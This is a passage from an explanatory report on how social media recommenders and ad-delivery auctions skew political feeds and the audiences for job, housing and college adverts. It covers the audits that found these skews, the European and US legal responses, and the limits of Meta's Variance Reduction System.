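The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. When bots trained on far-right histories switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A feedback loop that amplified everything people watched would have kept recommending far-right videos for longer.

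The same pull towards the middle appeared in the film simulation, where women's profiles moved towards the average. This pull seems welcome when it draws people away from far-right videos, but unwelcome when it draws them away from films that the majority ignores. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated their bot analysis using the videos' popularity, following recommendations had no consistent effect in either direction. These results don't support the idea that recommenders keep pushing people towards hits, though sixty videos may be too few to reveal a slow drift.

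A more important limit is that the study treats the real person's viewing as a record of their preferences. That person had been using YouTube for months or years, and past recommendations may have helped form those preferences. The bots can measure where the recommender leads a viewer next, but not how the viewer came to like far-right channels. The results also apply only after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content, and the histories came from desktop computers, not phones.

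### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different interventions. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who were used to it and found no effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they did this on X. Their new result came from switching an algorithm on, which Meta's studies did not test. Neither project found an effect on affective polarisation.

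The studies also measured different outcomes. A group can move to the right on Ukraine without its members disliking the other party any more than before. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which might take far longer than a few weeks to change. The YouTube study didn't measure opinions, so it can't contradict a finding about them.

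The platforms also had very different algorithms. About half of the posts collected from X's feeds were political, while Cunningham says 14% of what Facebook users saw was political. X's algorithm showed people more politics than a chronological feed did, whereas Facebook's and Instagram's showed them less. Timing may also matter. By autumn 2020, Facebook had already cut back on partisan content and most voters had probably made up their minds about the election, whereas the Trump investigations were still developing in summer 2023.

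In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that X's algorithm promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which at that time happened to be conservative content. The same objective could favour the left in another country or year, so the conservative tilt on X does not mean that algorithms in general favour conservatives.

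The difference in starting point seems to us the most convincing explanation, but there is little evidence for it. If an algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow, leaving a platform should have more effect than switching feeds, because it removes those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook. The 2018 study reported lower political polarisation, but Cunningham points out that much of the effect came from a question about which news people had seen, and that the two measures of affective polarisation showed no significant change. The 2020 study found fewer reported votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

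### Experiments that could decide

Researchers could run a better test by recruiting people who had just joined a platform and had no history with its algorithm. They would randomly give half of them the algorithmic feed and half the chronological one, then switch half of each group after a year. During the switch, they could restore the original list of followed accounts for some of the people losing the algorithm. If followed accounts explain the asymmetry, feeds and perhaps opinions should move back only for the people whose lists were restored. Each group would need about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, and more if many dropped out.

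If researchers ran the same experiment on several platforms, with the same questions about issues and feelings towards each party, they could tell whether results differ because of the platform or because of the outcome measured. To measure effects on friends and authors, they would have to assign whole networks of connected people to one feed or the other, which probably requires the company's cooperation.

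Data on political opinions can't show whether a feedback loop widens unequal access to jobs or audiences. A platform could test this by splitting its users into two separate pools. In one pool, the recommender would retrain only on responses to its own choices. In the other, it would also learn from responses to a small share of items shown at random. Suppose women start as 40% of the audience for engineering adverts in both pools. If their share kept falling in the first pool but not in the second, the loop would be enlarging the difference. If it stayed at 40% in the first pool and rose in the second, the loop would be preserving an old mistake.

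## Are unequal audiences for job, housing and college adverts discrimination?

A job advert aimed at every adult in a city can still reach almost only men on its first day, before any feedback loop has had time to affect who sees it. Whether this is discrimination depends partly on what caused the skew, and partly on whether men being more interested would justify it.

### How a neutral advert gets a skewed audience

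Meta's advert auction calculates each advert's total value by multiplying the bid by the predicted chance of a click and adding a quality score. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job advert aimed at everyone, and all the quality scores are zero. The platform predicts a click rate of 0.03 for a man and 0.02 for a woman, and the strongest rival advert has a total value of 0.025 for both. The job advert's total value is 0.03 for the man and 0.02 for the woman, so he sees the job advert and she sees the rival's.

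Competition between advertisers can also make a job advert's audience unequal, even if the platform expects women and men to be equally interested. If clothing and cosmetics companies bid heavily for women's attention, the job advert has to beat higher bids to reach a woman than to reach a man.

| Situation | Job advert's value (man / woman) | Strongest rival's value (man / woman) | Who sees the job advert |
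|---|---|---|---|
| Lower predicted interest among women | 0.030 / 0.020 | 0.025 / 0.025 | Only the man |
| Stronger competition for women | 0.030 / 0.030 | 0.025 / 0.035 | Only the man |
| Lower predicted interest, bid raised to $1.50 | 0.045 / 0.030 | 0.025 / 0.025 | Both |
| Stronger competition, bid raised to $1.50 | 0.045 / 0.045 | 0.025 / 0.035 | Both |

A larger bid removes the skew in both cases, so an employer with little money is more likely to miss women without meaning to.

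Skew can also come from how people respond once the advert is running. Suppose the platform at first predicts a 3% click rate for everyone, but the advert's photograph shows only men at work and women click 2% of the time. The platform lowers its prediction for women, and the first row of the table then applies.

In a real campaign the rival adverts change from moment to moment, and depending on their values, the auction can turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a much larger difference in who sees an advert. If the rivals' values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, the job advert from the first row wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. With equal numbers of auctions for men and women, the audience is 60% men, which matches the three-to-two difference in predicted interest. But if the rivals' values are spread evenly between 0.015 and 0.035, the advert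 wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women, so the audience is 75% men.

### Testing adverts in pairs

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sued Facebook over housing adverts, and the company replied that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system caused discrimination. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) provided some evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*, after spending over $8,500 on hundreds of their own adverts, which people viewed millions of times.

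The researchers ran adverts side by side, aimed at the same people with the same budget, and changed one feature. If a single advert's audience is 60% women, the reason may be that more women than men were online that day. Two adverts running at the same time share those conditions, so a difference between their audiences suggests that the changed feature caused it. If each advert reaches 1,000 people, and one audience is 55% men and the other 50%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in 40.

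The researchers used voter records to build audiences in which everyone from some regions was Black and everyone from the others was White, so they could infer viewers' race from the region where the advert appeared.

An advert's content alone had a large effect on who saw it. Audiences were over 80% men for adverts about bodybuilding, over 90% women for cosmetics, over 85% Black for hip-hop and over 80% White for country music. When the researchers paired a stereotypically male headline and text with a stereotypically female picture, the advert reached mostly women, in the same proportion as an advert that was stereotypically female throughout.

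In one experiment, researchers separated Facebook's own predictions from viewers' reactions by making pictures in adverts more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Adverts with invisible "male" and "female" pictures reached significantly different audiences. Since viewers couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software had probably classified them and predicted who would be interested.

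Ali and colleagues then advertised real jobs and homes, asking Facebook to optimise for clicks. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% men and 72% White, adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% women, and adverts for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The audience for some housing adverts was over 72% Black, compared with about 51% for others with the same targeting and budget. They warn that these figures describe their own adverts, not job and housing adverts in general.

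An advert's budget also affected the gender mix of its audience. The same advert, aimed at the same people, reached an audience that was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019). They studied an advert for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries and was meant to be gender-neutral. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest can't explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute it to competition among advertisers, which makes younger women more expensive to reach.

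### Similar jobs, similar colleges

The platform could respond to the lumber and cashier results by arguing that different people may be qualified for each job. US law lets employers aim adverts at qualified people, so a skew that only reflected qualifications might be lawful.

Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann designed an audit to test this objection in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They paired adverts for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed in their share of women. For example, driving for Domino's and for the grocery service Instacart requires similar skills, but Domino's drivers are more often men. If qualifications explained the skew, the two adverts should have reached similar audiences. On Facebook, the audiences differed significantly, in the same direction as the companies' existing workforces.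 The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so advertising jobs online does not inevitably produce it.

The audit's design controls for qualifications but not for job seekers' preferences. Perhaps more women than men use Instacart and like the idea of working for it. The audit shows that Facebook's ad delivery followed the existing split of men and women between companies, but not how far job seekers' preferences followed it too.

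In 2024 the same three researchers applied the method to American colleges. They paired adverts from for-profit colleges and public universities that had historically attracted different racial groups. Although the targeting was neutral, Meta showed the for-profit colleges' adverts disproportionately to Black users and the public universities' adverts disproportionately to White users. This skew is more worrying than one between adverts for two delivery companies, because some for-profit colleges have faced legal action for misleading students about costs and job prospects, so seeing more of their adverts can be a disadvantage.

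Global Witness, a campaign group, tested job adverts in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, Facebook mostly showed adverts for mechanics to men and adverts for preschool teachers to women, and the group found similar biases across the six countries. In an earlier British test, men made up 96% of the people who saw its mechanic advert, and women made up 95% of those who saw its nursery nurse advert. These gaps are large, but the tests, like the lumber and cashier tests, compare jobs that men and women already apply for at very different rates.

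Employers can only partly correct the skew through an advert's design. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, describes a 2019 ProPublica investigation in which men made up 87% of the audience for a company's construction jobs. When a construction workers' union bought adverts that featured women, Meta still showed them to an audience that was two-thirds men. In 2022 Levi Kaplan and colleagues varied the people pictured in adverts and found that Facebook showed images of Black people more to Black users, and images of older people more to older users. But images of young women went disproportionately to men aged 55 and over, so the software was not simply showing users pictures of people like themselves.

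Most of these audits are several years old. Meta has since introduced a correction system for housing, job and credit adverts in the United States, so the 2019 and 2021 figures can't be used to judge what Americans see today. The college study is the best evidence that skew continued after those early tests, because the correction system does not cover education.

### Relevance against equal access

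Brody reports that Meta defends its delivery by saying it shows people the adverts most relevant to them, and that any discrepancies even out at scale. Relevance matters because showing a welding job to someone who would never take it uses up a space that could have held an advert she wanted, and gets the employer fewer applicants for its money. Men and women apply for different jobs on average, and Facebook did not create that difference. Few people would accuse a firm of discrimination merely for advertising in a builders' trade magazine, even though most of its readers are men.

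The claim that discrepancies even out is less convincing. If men see adverts for engineers and women see the same number of adverts for cashiers, men are still shown better-paid jobs.

Brody rejects the relevance defence altogether, drawing on court cases about segregated American railways. Railway companies had argued that few Black passengers wanted certain services. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court answered that low demand from a group could not justify denying one of its members equal treatment. It ruled similarly in *Henderson v. United States* (1950), about a dining car. It doesn't help a passenger who is refused a seat that people like him are usually served. Brody argues that a platform likewise can't excuse steering an opportunity away from a woman by saying that relatively few women want it.

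The comparison is imperfect because the railways separated people openly by race, whereas a delivery system might not use race as an input at all. The passengers had also asked for a seat, while nobody asks for an advert, and a woman who misses one can still search for the job. But employers advertise because many suitable people aren't searching, and she can't look for a scheme she has never heard of.

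The auction example supports part of Brody's argument. Suppose the platform correctly predicts that 30 of 1,000 men and 20 of 1,000 women would click. If it knows only these averages, and the rival's value stays at 0.025, all the men see the advert and none of the women do. The 20 interested women, two-fifths of all the interested people, miss the job advert because the other 980 women would not click, even though they are as interested as the 30 men. A platform that could identify the 50 interested people individually would show the advert to all of them. Relevance is therefore a good defence of accurate predictions about individuals, but it is a poor defence of treating a person as an average member of her group.

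Relevance also can't justify skew that comes from competition between advertisers. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, women were shown the advert less often than men even though they were more likely to click on it. A real difference in interest doesn't justify a larger difference in exposure either, as when men's interest exceeds women's by three to two but the audience is 75% men. A platform that uses relevance as a defence should therefore have to show how large the difference in interest is, and that the difference in exposure is no larger. Even then, the difference in interest may come from past exclusion, which is why critics want adverts for jobs and homes to follow different rules from adverts for shoes.

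### The Dutch and French decisions

Discrimination law usually distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a trait such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule or practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Skewed delivery fits the second category more easily, because the same formula applies to everyone. The dispute over relevance then becomes a dispute over justification, and the outcome depends largely on who has to prove it.

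On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job adverts to Dutch Facebook users (Opinion 2025-17, described in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Global Witness had brought its findings to the Institute together with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation.

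According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the two organisations, the Institute reasoned that showing job adverts on Facebook is a "service" under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta may not discriminate in providing it. Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, and the Institute decided that Meta had failed to rebut it. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them.

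This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, because outsiders can measure an advert's audience, but only Meta has the data to show whether a difference in interest explains an imbalance. On this account, the duty of care requires Meta to investigate and counteract stereotyping, but not necessarily to show every job to as many women as men.

KVIA reports that the Institute said Facebook must revise its algorithm. But the Institute's opinions are not legally binding, so only a court could force the company to act.

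The Global Witness investigation also led to complaints by Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French organisation Fondation des Femmes. On October 10, 2025, France's independent rights watchdog, the Defender of Rights, decided that Meta's system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination based on sex. Meta rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The watchdog had recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to make job adverts non-discriminatory and had given them three months to respond, according to LexisNexis. This decision isn't binding either. The Defender can publicise a company's refusal but cannot fine it.

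Two public bodies have thus accepted that skewed delivery can be indirect discrimination, and neither could order Meta to change it.

### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The most direct American test is a lawsuit over college adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, filed its complaint (*ERC v. Meta Complaint*, 2025) in a Washington, D.C. court on February 11, alleging racial discrimination in access to higher education. It says Meta steers for-profit colleges' adverts disproportionately to Black users and public colleges' adverts disproportionately to White users, a pattern similar to the one the 2024 audit found.

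The centre relies on two local laws, the D.C. Human Rights Act and the D.C. Consumer Protection Procedures Act. It argues that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations under the first, meaning businesses that must serve everyone without discrimination. On this argument, useful adverts are part of the service. If Meta shows Black users a worse selection, they get a lower-quality service than other users while giving Meta as much in return.

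The consumer claim is that Meta misleads its users. Meta tells them it chooses adverts for their relevance to each individual, but the centre says it relies on group stereotypes. Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, compares this to two 1968 decisions in which the US Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by not disclosing that they refused Black tenants.

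On July 24, 2025, the court refused to dismiss any part of the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. The court called the allegations "archetypal" discrimination claims and held that, if proven, they would amount to both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. The centre must still prove its case, and Meta can still argue that differences in interest explain the audiences. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing in late 2025.

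The two claims would lead to different remedies. Meta might answer the deception claim by describing its system more candidly, without changing who sees which college's adverts. A remedy under the Human Rights Act would address how Meta delivers the adverts.

When an advertiser chooses to reach everyone and the platform shows the advert mainly to men, it is hard to blame the advertiser. Section 230 has often shielded platforms from liability for other people's adverts. Ali and colleagues suggested in 2019 that their results could make it harder for platforms to present themselves as neutral publishers, because Facebook's own software produced the skew.

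### The US housing department's retreat

Disparate impact is the legal theory that best fits skewed ad delivery, but HUD, which sued Facebook in 2019, is now trying to drop it. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its rules on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against housing discrimination (HUD, 2026). The rules let someone establish a violation by showing that a practice has a discriminatory effect, without proving intent, unless the practice has a legally sufficient justification. HUD wants to leave such questions to the courts.

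The proposal follows a 2025 executive order by President Trump, which says the law should guarantee equality of opportunity, not outcomes. The order also objects that disparate impact creates an almost insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The first objection applies poorly to adverts, because learning that a flat is available is an opportunity that comes before any outcome, such as getting the lease. The second does not account for the justification defence in HUD's own rules, though a company may find that defence expensive to prove.

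In August, HUD (2026) added a more serious argument when it proposed to remove disparate impact from a second set of rules, which apply to organisations that receive federal money. It argued that organisations can't avoid liability without checking their results by race, and that this pushes them into "racial balancing", which the Constitution generally forbids. The argument has some force for advert delivery, because a platform can't tell whether its housing adverts have a racial skew without estimating its users' race, and it has to use those estimates, at least indirectly, to correct the skew. Defenders of disparate impact can reply that the platform's predictions already sort people in ways that correlate with race, so refusing to measure the result doesn't make the system neutral.

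The August proposal matters little to a company that sells adverts, unless the company takes federal housing money. Williams (2026), in *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations*, reports that it made no further changes to the Fair Housing Act rules and was open for public comment until October 9. The January plan was still a proposal at that point.

If the rules were deleted, private groups could still sue, but they would have less help. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and HUD acknowledges this in its notice. Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026) reports that HUD has already withdrawn its 2024 guidance on how the Act applies to housing and credit adverts on digital platforms. The withdrawal took effect in September 2025, but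 HUD didn't announce it in the official register until the following April. HUD told companies not to treat the old guidance as authoritative.

Other departments have gone further. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. In July 2026 the Education Department began treating a school policy's disproportionate harm to one group as discrimination only if the harm is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

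By contrast, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. Brody recommends that states also use their consumer protection laws, because unfair trade practice claims face a different legal test and might survive even if courts narrow disparate impact. Americans' protection against skewed adverts will probably depend increasingly on which state they live in.

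### Adverts as a source of understanding

Courts and audits treat an advert as an opportunity that someone either gets or misses. In *Beyond Distributive Justice*, Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026) argue that adverts also carry ideas people use to make sense of their own lives, so skewed delivery can cause a second kind of harm.

They build on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people can't make sense of an important part of their experience because society lacks the concepts for it or has distorted them. Fricker's best-known example is a woman whose employer harassed her before the term "sexual harassment" existed. She suffered, but had trouble explaining what was wrong, even to herself.

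Quaresmini and colleagues describe two ways adverts could contribute to this. In hermeneutical deprivation, a group rarely sees information it needs. If campaigns about Alzheimer's disease reach only older people, a younger person with early symptoms may not connect them with the disease or know where to get help. In hermeneutical distortion, people see too much of a narrow message. Someone who repeatedly sees adverts listing vague symptoms of ADHD may wrongly conclude that they have it.

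If Black and White students saw equal numbers of college adverts, but nearly all those shown to Black students promoted for-profit colleges, a count of adverts would show no inequality. Yet Black students would be getting a distorted picture of higher education. Personalisation also makes such patterns hard to notice. A woman can't see which jobs Facebook is advertising to her male neighbour, so she may think her options are narrow because of her own choices or luck. Quaresmini and colleagues warn that isolating people in similar positions makes it harder for them to recognise a shared problem.

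The evidence is thin so far. Researchers analysed British surveys from 1986 and 1987 about AIDS adverts. Heterosexual respondents were less likely than homosexual respondents to report high exposure to the campaign. Among people who had seen the adverts, more reported moderate or no change in their behaviour than substantial change. This suggests that reaching people is not enough to change what they do, but the patterns are only correlations, and behaviour is a rough guide to what people understood. The researchers present the surveys as an illustration, not as evidence about online platforms.

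The theory also fits some adverts better than others. A health campaign can give someone a concept they lacked, but a single advert for a warehouse job seldom does. Fricker was also mainly concerned with gaps in what a whole society understands. With targeted adverts, the concept exists but some people don't receive it, and Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that this extends her account. The case for calling this a distinct injustice is strongest when a group misses a whole category of information for years.

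The researchers showed how a platform might account for such harm by adding a penalty for it to a model that chooses who sees an advert. In their simulations, maximising economic value alone systematically under-served the disadvantaged group. When missing the advert seriously harmed people's understanding, rules requiring fair exposure reduced that harm with a modest loss of economic value. But giving the harm a large weight without such rules could concentrate the adverts heavily on the disadvantaged group.

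## What happened when advert audiences were evened out

In January 2023 Meta began applying a fair-exposure rule to real housing adverts in the United States. The rule resulted from the case HUD started over Facebook's housing adverts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to build a system that would make the audience for each housing advert more closely match the people eligible to see it. Meta also paid $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time. Meta called the system the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and later chose to use it for job and credit adverts too.

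### Measuring the gap

VRS counts impressions. An impression is one showing of an advert to one person, so someone who sees the same advert three times accounts for three impressions. For each group, such as women, Meta calculates two shares:

eligible ratio = impressions of any advert that eligible members of the group received in the past 30 days ÷ impressions of any advert that all eligible people received in the past 30 days

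delivery ratio = this advert's impressions that went to the group ÷ all of this advert's impressions

The variance adds up the gaps between the two ratios, ignoring minus signs, and halves the total:

variance = ½ × (|eligible − delivery| for one group + |eligible − delivery| for the next + …)

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men get 0.4 of the advert's impressions and women get 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. A tenth of the impressions would have to go to men instead of women for the audience to match the eligible ratios.

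Meta does this calculation once for gender, which it takes from users' profiles, and once for race, which it has to estimate. It combines a person's surname and postcode with census statistics to get a probability for each of four groups (Black, Hispanic, White and other), and assigns the person to a group if that group's probability is above 50%.

### Adjusting the bids

When a group gets too few of an advert's impressions, VRS raises the advertiser's bid for people likely to belong to it. Suppose an advert for a flat has the same auction values as the job advert in the earlier example, 0.03 for a man and 0.02 for a woman against a rival's 0.025, so only the man sees it. If VRS multiplies the bid for the woman by 1.5, the advert's value for her rises to 0.03 and she sees it too. If it multiplies the bid for the man by 0.8, the value for him falls to 0.024 and he no longer sees it.

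Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* how the software decides whether to raise or lower a bid without being given anyone's gender or race. It receives a numerical summary of the person's activity on Meta's platforms and the advert's latest variance. It has learned from simulated auctions which kinds of people the advert should be shown to if the gap is to narrow, as it tends to when they see it. Gender and race have separate models, and the system does not raise the bid if the two models give conflicting results for a person.

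VRS relies on the same correlations between behaviour and gender that made Special Ad Audiences fail. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if VRS achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the demographic details directly. Anyone who accepts HUD's recent argument against "racial balancing" could therefore object to VRS, even though it is never given an individual's race.

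In a two-week test on Meta's platforms, a version that could only raise bids cut the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for race. A version that could also lower bids cut it by 76% and 54%. Showing an advert to fewer people in the favoured group is an effective way to improve the score, even if no more people in other groups see it.

### The targets

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for "coverage", the percentage of housing adverts that had to stay within a given variance from their eligible audience, and raised them in stages during 2023. The settlement did not require every advert to match its eligible audience. The table covers adverts with at least 300 impressions. Its figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance.

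| Variance limit | Target for April 2023 | Meta's result | Target from December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| Gender, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% |

According to Guidehouse, Meta narrowly met the final race targets in the last four months of 2023, with 81.3% of adverts within the 10% limit and 58.8% within the 5% limit. These targets still allowed about one housing advert in five to exceed the 10% limit.

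Meta proposed Guidehouse for the job and paid its fees, with the department's consent. The firm recalculated the coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each advert and got exactly the same answers. This checked Meta's arithmetic, but as Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse ran no adverts of its own and had little way to verify the totals.

Guidehouse also tested the method on simulated users and adverts, and found that the results depended heavily on how Meta estimated race. Raising the probability threshold for assigning someone to a racial group from 50% to 60% increased the average variance from 5.0% to 9.3% and reduced the share of adverts within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 12.9%. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable because it is common practice. The random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy made its results look worse, because it increased the measured variance on average.

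### Value choices inside the metric

The formula looks technical, but each part of it settles a question about fairness that people could reasonably answer differently.

The baseline gives more weight to heavy users. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible for an advert, and in the past month each man saw 300 adverts of any kind and each woman saw 200. The men's eligible ratio is then 60%, so an advert that gives men 60% of its impressions has no variance. This choice is practical because Meta can only show an advert to someone who opens the app. But an agency that wants to reach a town's residents equally would use the town's population, and Timmaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline could come from population figures or a legal mandate. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, that the goal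 should not depend on past ad delivery.

Counting impressions instead of people can hide a large inequality. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advert for a flat that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. The advert has zero variance for gender, although a hundred times as many men as women know about the flat.

An advert can also meet the limits while excluding a small group. If Black people account for 10% of the eligible ratio but receive none of an advert's impressions, and White people receive that 10% instead, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, which passes the looser test. Because Meta measures gender and race separately, an advert that goes only to Black men and White women, in equal numbers, could score perfectly on both while reaching no Black women.

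Coverage counts every advert equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues tested how much this could matter on a sample of 32,867 American political adverts from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. A platform with an 81% target could exempt 78.9% of impressions by exempting the largest 19% of adverts, whereas a random 19% of adverts would contain only about 19% of impressions. The targets would allow Meta to favour large advertisers in this way, though nobody has shown that it does, and housing adverts may vary less in size than political ones. The researchers recommend separate targets for large and small adverts.

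The formula doesn't account for interest in the advert either. Timmaraju and colleagues say that people can read the rule in two ways. If everyone the advertiser targeted counts as qualified for the advert, the rule gives equally qualified people an equal chance of seeing it. If many of them don't want to move house, it evens out exposure regardless of who would want the flat. A platform that defends skew as relevance would object to the second reading. The rule also compares the actual audience only with the one the advertiser targeted, so an advert aimed at a mostly White suburb can reach a mostly White audience with no variance.

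### The same advert with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside Meta by running identical adverts with and without the housing label, which switches the system on. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing adverts, so they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. Each advert had a budget of $20 for 24 hours and an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. They tested each of the six adverts three times for race and three times for gender, making 36 paired tests.

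VRS did what the settlement required. In all 18 race tests, it reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. The gender tests are less informative, because the variance was under 5% in 15 of 18 even without VRS.

One weakness is that the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average make-up of the audiences that VRS produced, 42% Black and 58% White. This assumes that the system hits its target on average. A separate check supports the assumption, since Meta could match more White than Black voters to accounts, and the matched audiences were about 43% Black and 57% White.

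With VRS on, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. Advertisers pay this extra cost without being told, because Meta does not report how VRS changes the bids. A charity with a fixed budget for advertising cheap flats would reach fewer people. The two adverts in each pair ran on separate audiences to stop them from competing with each other, so differences between rival advertisers may account for some of the gap in individual tests.

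VRS evened out the hair-product advert's audience much less when the researchers labelled it as an employment or credit advert than when they labelled it as housing. With the housing label, the audience was 43–44% Black, compared with 60–65% when VRS was off. With the employment or credit label, it was still 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test covered one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta held its voluntary extension to a looser standard than the one it had agreed with the government.

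### Levelling down

A system can close a gap by giving more to the group that has less or taking from the group that has more. Taking without giving is called levelling down. Suppose men and women have equal eligible ratios and everyone who sees an advert sees it once.

| Outcome | Men reached | Women reached | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Move impressions from men to women | 500 | 500 | 0% |
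| Show the advert to more women | 600 | 600 | 0% |
| Show the advert to fewer people | 380 | 380 | 0% |

The metric scores the last three outcomes equally, though in the final one 20 women lose the advert along with 220 men.

Something like this happened to the hair-product advert, which Meta's software would normally show mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, including all three for gender, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell a lot without a corresponding rise in the other's. Six comparisons of one advert can't show how often this happens to housing adverts.

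Ebadolahi says that no demographic group benefits from levelling down. That is true if the only benefit of an advert is seeing it, but women can also benefit from having fewer rivals for a flat, which only one household can get. If one viewer in the table gets the flat and all have the same chance, the probability that it goes to a woman rises from 40% to 50% in the final row, because fewer men are competing for it. Having fewer rivals doesn't help with a loan that a bank will give to anyone who qualifies. Even for a flat, women would do as well in the other two corrected outcomes, and more of them would hear about it. Imana and colleagues suggest prohibiting VRS from reducing an advert's total impressions and having Meta bear part of the cost.

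### Splitting the budget

To find out whether the lost reach was inevitable, the researchers tried a simpler method. They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the great majority of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. The researchers do not give an average gain, and they warn that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions.

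Splitting the budget reserves money for each group, so the platform can't spend it all on whoever is cheapest to reach. It is also easy to explain, and advertisers can see what each campaign bought. But housing, job and credit advertisers on Meta can't target by gender or race, so Meta would have to split their budgets for them. The number of campaigns also grows quickly: two genders, four racial groups and six age bands would need 48, leaving each with about 42 cents of a $20 budget. A campaign that openly sets aside money by race is probably also easier to challenge in an American court than one that shifts bids based on behaviour.

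### A state agency's Google campaign

In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) tried a version of budget splitting with an American state agency that was advertising a website for people starting businesses. Women own only 39% of American businesses, and the agency wanted its Google Search adverts to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population. It ran two campaigns, one designed to get as many clicks as possible and the other to get as many "conversions", meaning further clicks on the site that showed real interest. Over 31 weeks in 2024, the clicks campaign consistently favoured men.

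Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and advertisers can't target the unknown group on its own. Leaving these users out would be a bad choice for a public agency, because earlier research suggests they are more likely to be poor or non-binary. The researchers therefore ran two campaigns side by side, one for women and one for men, and alternated which of them also included unknown users. They gave the two campaigns equal budgets.

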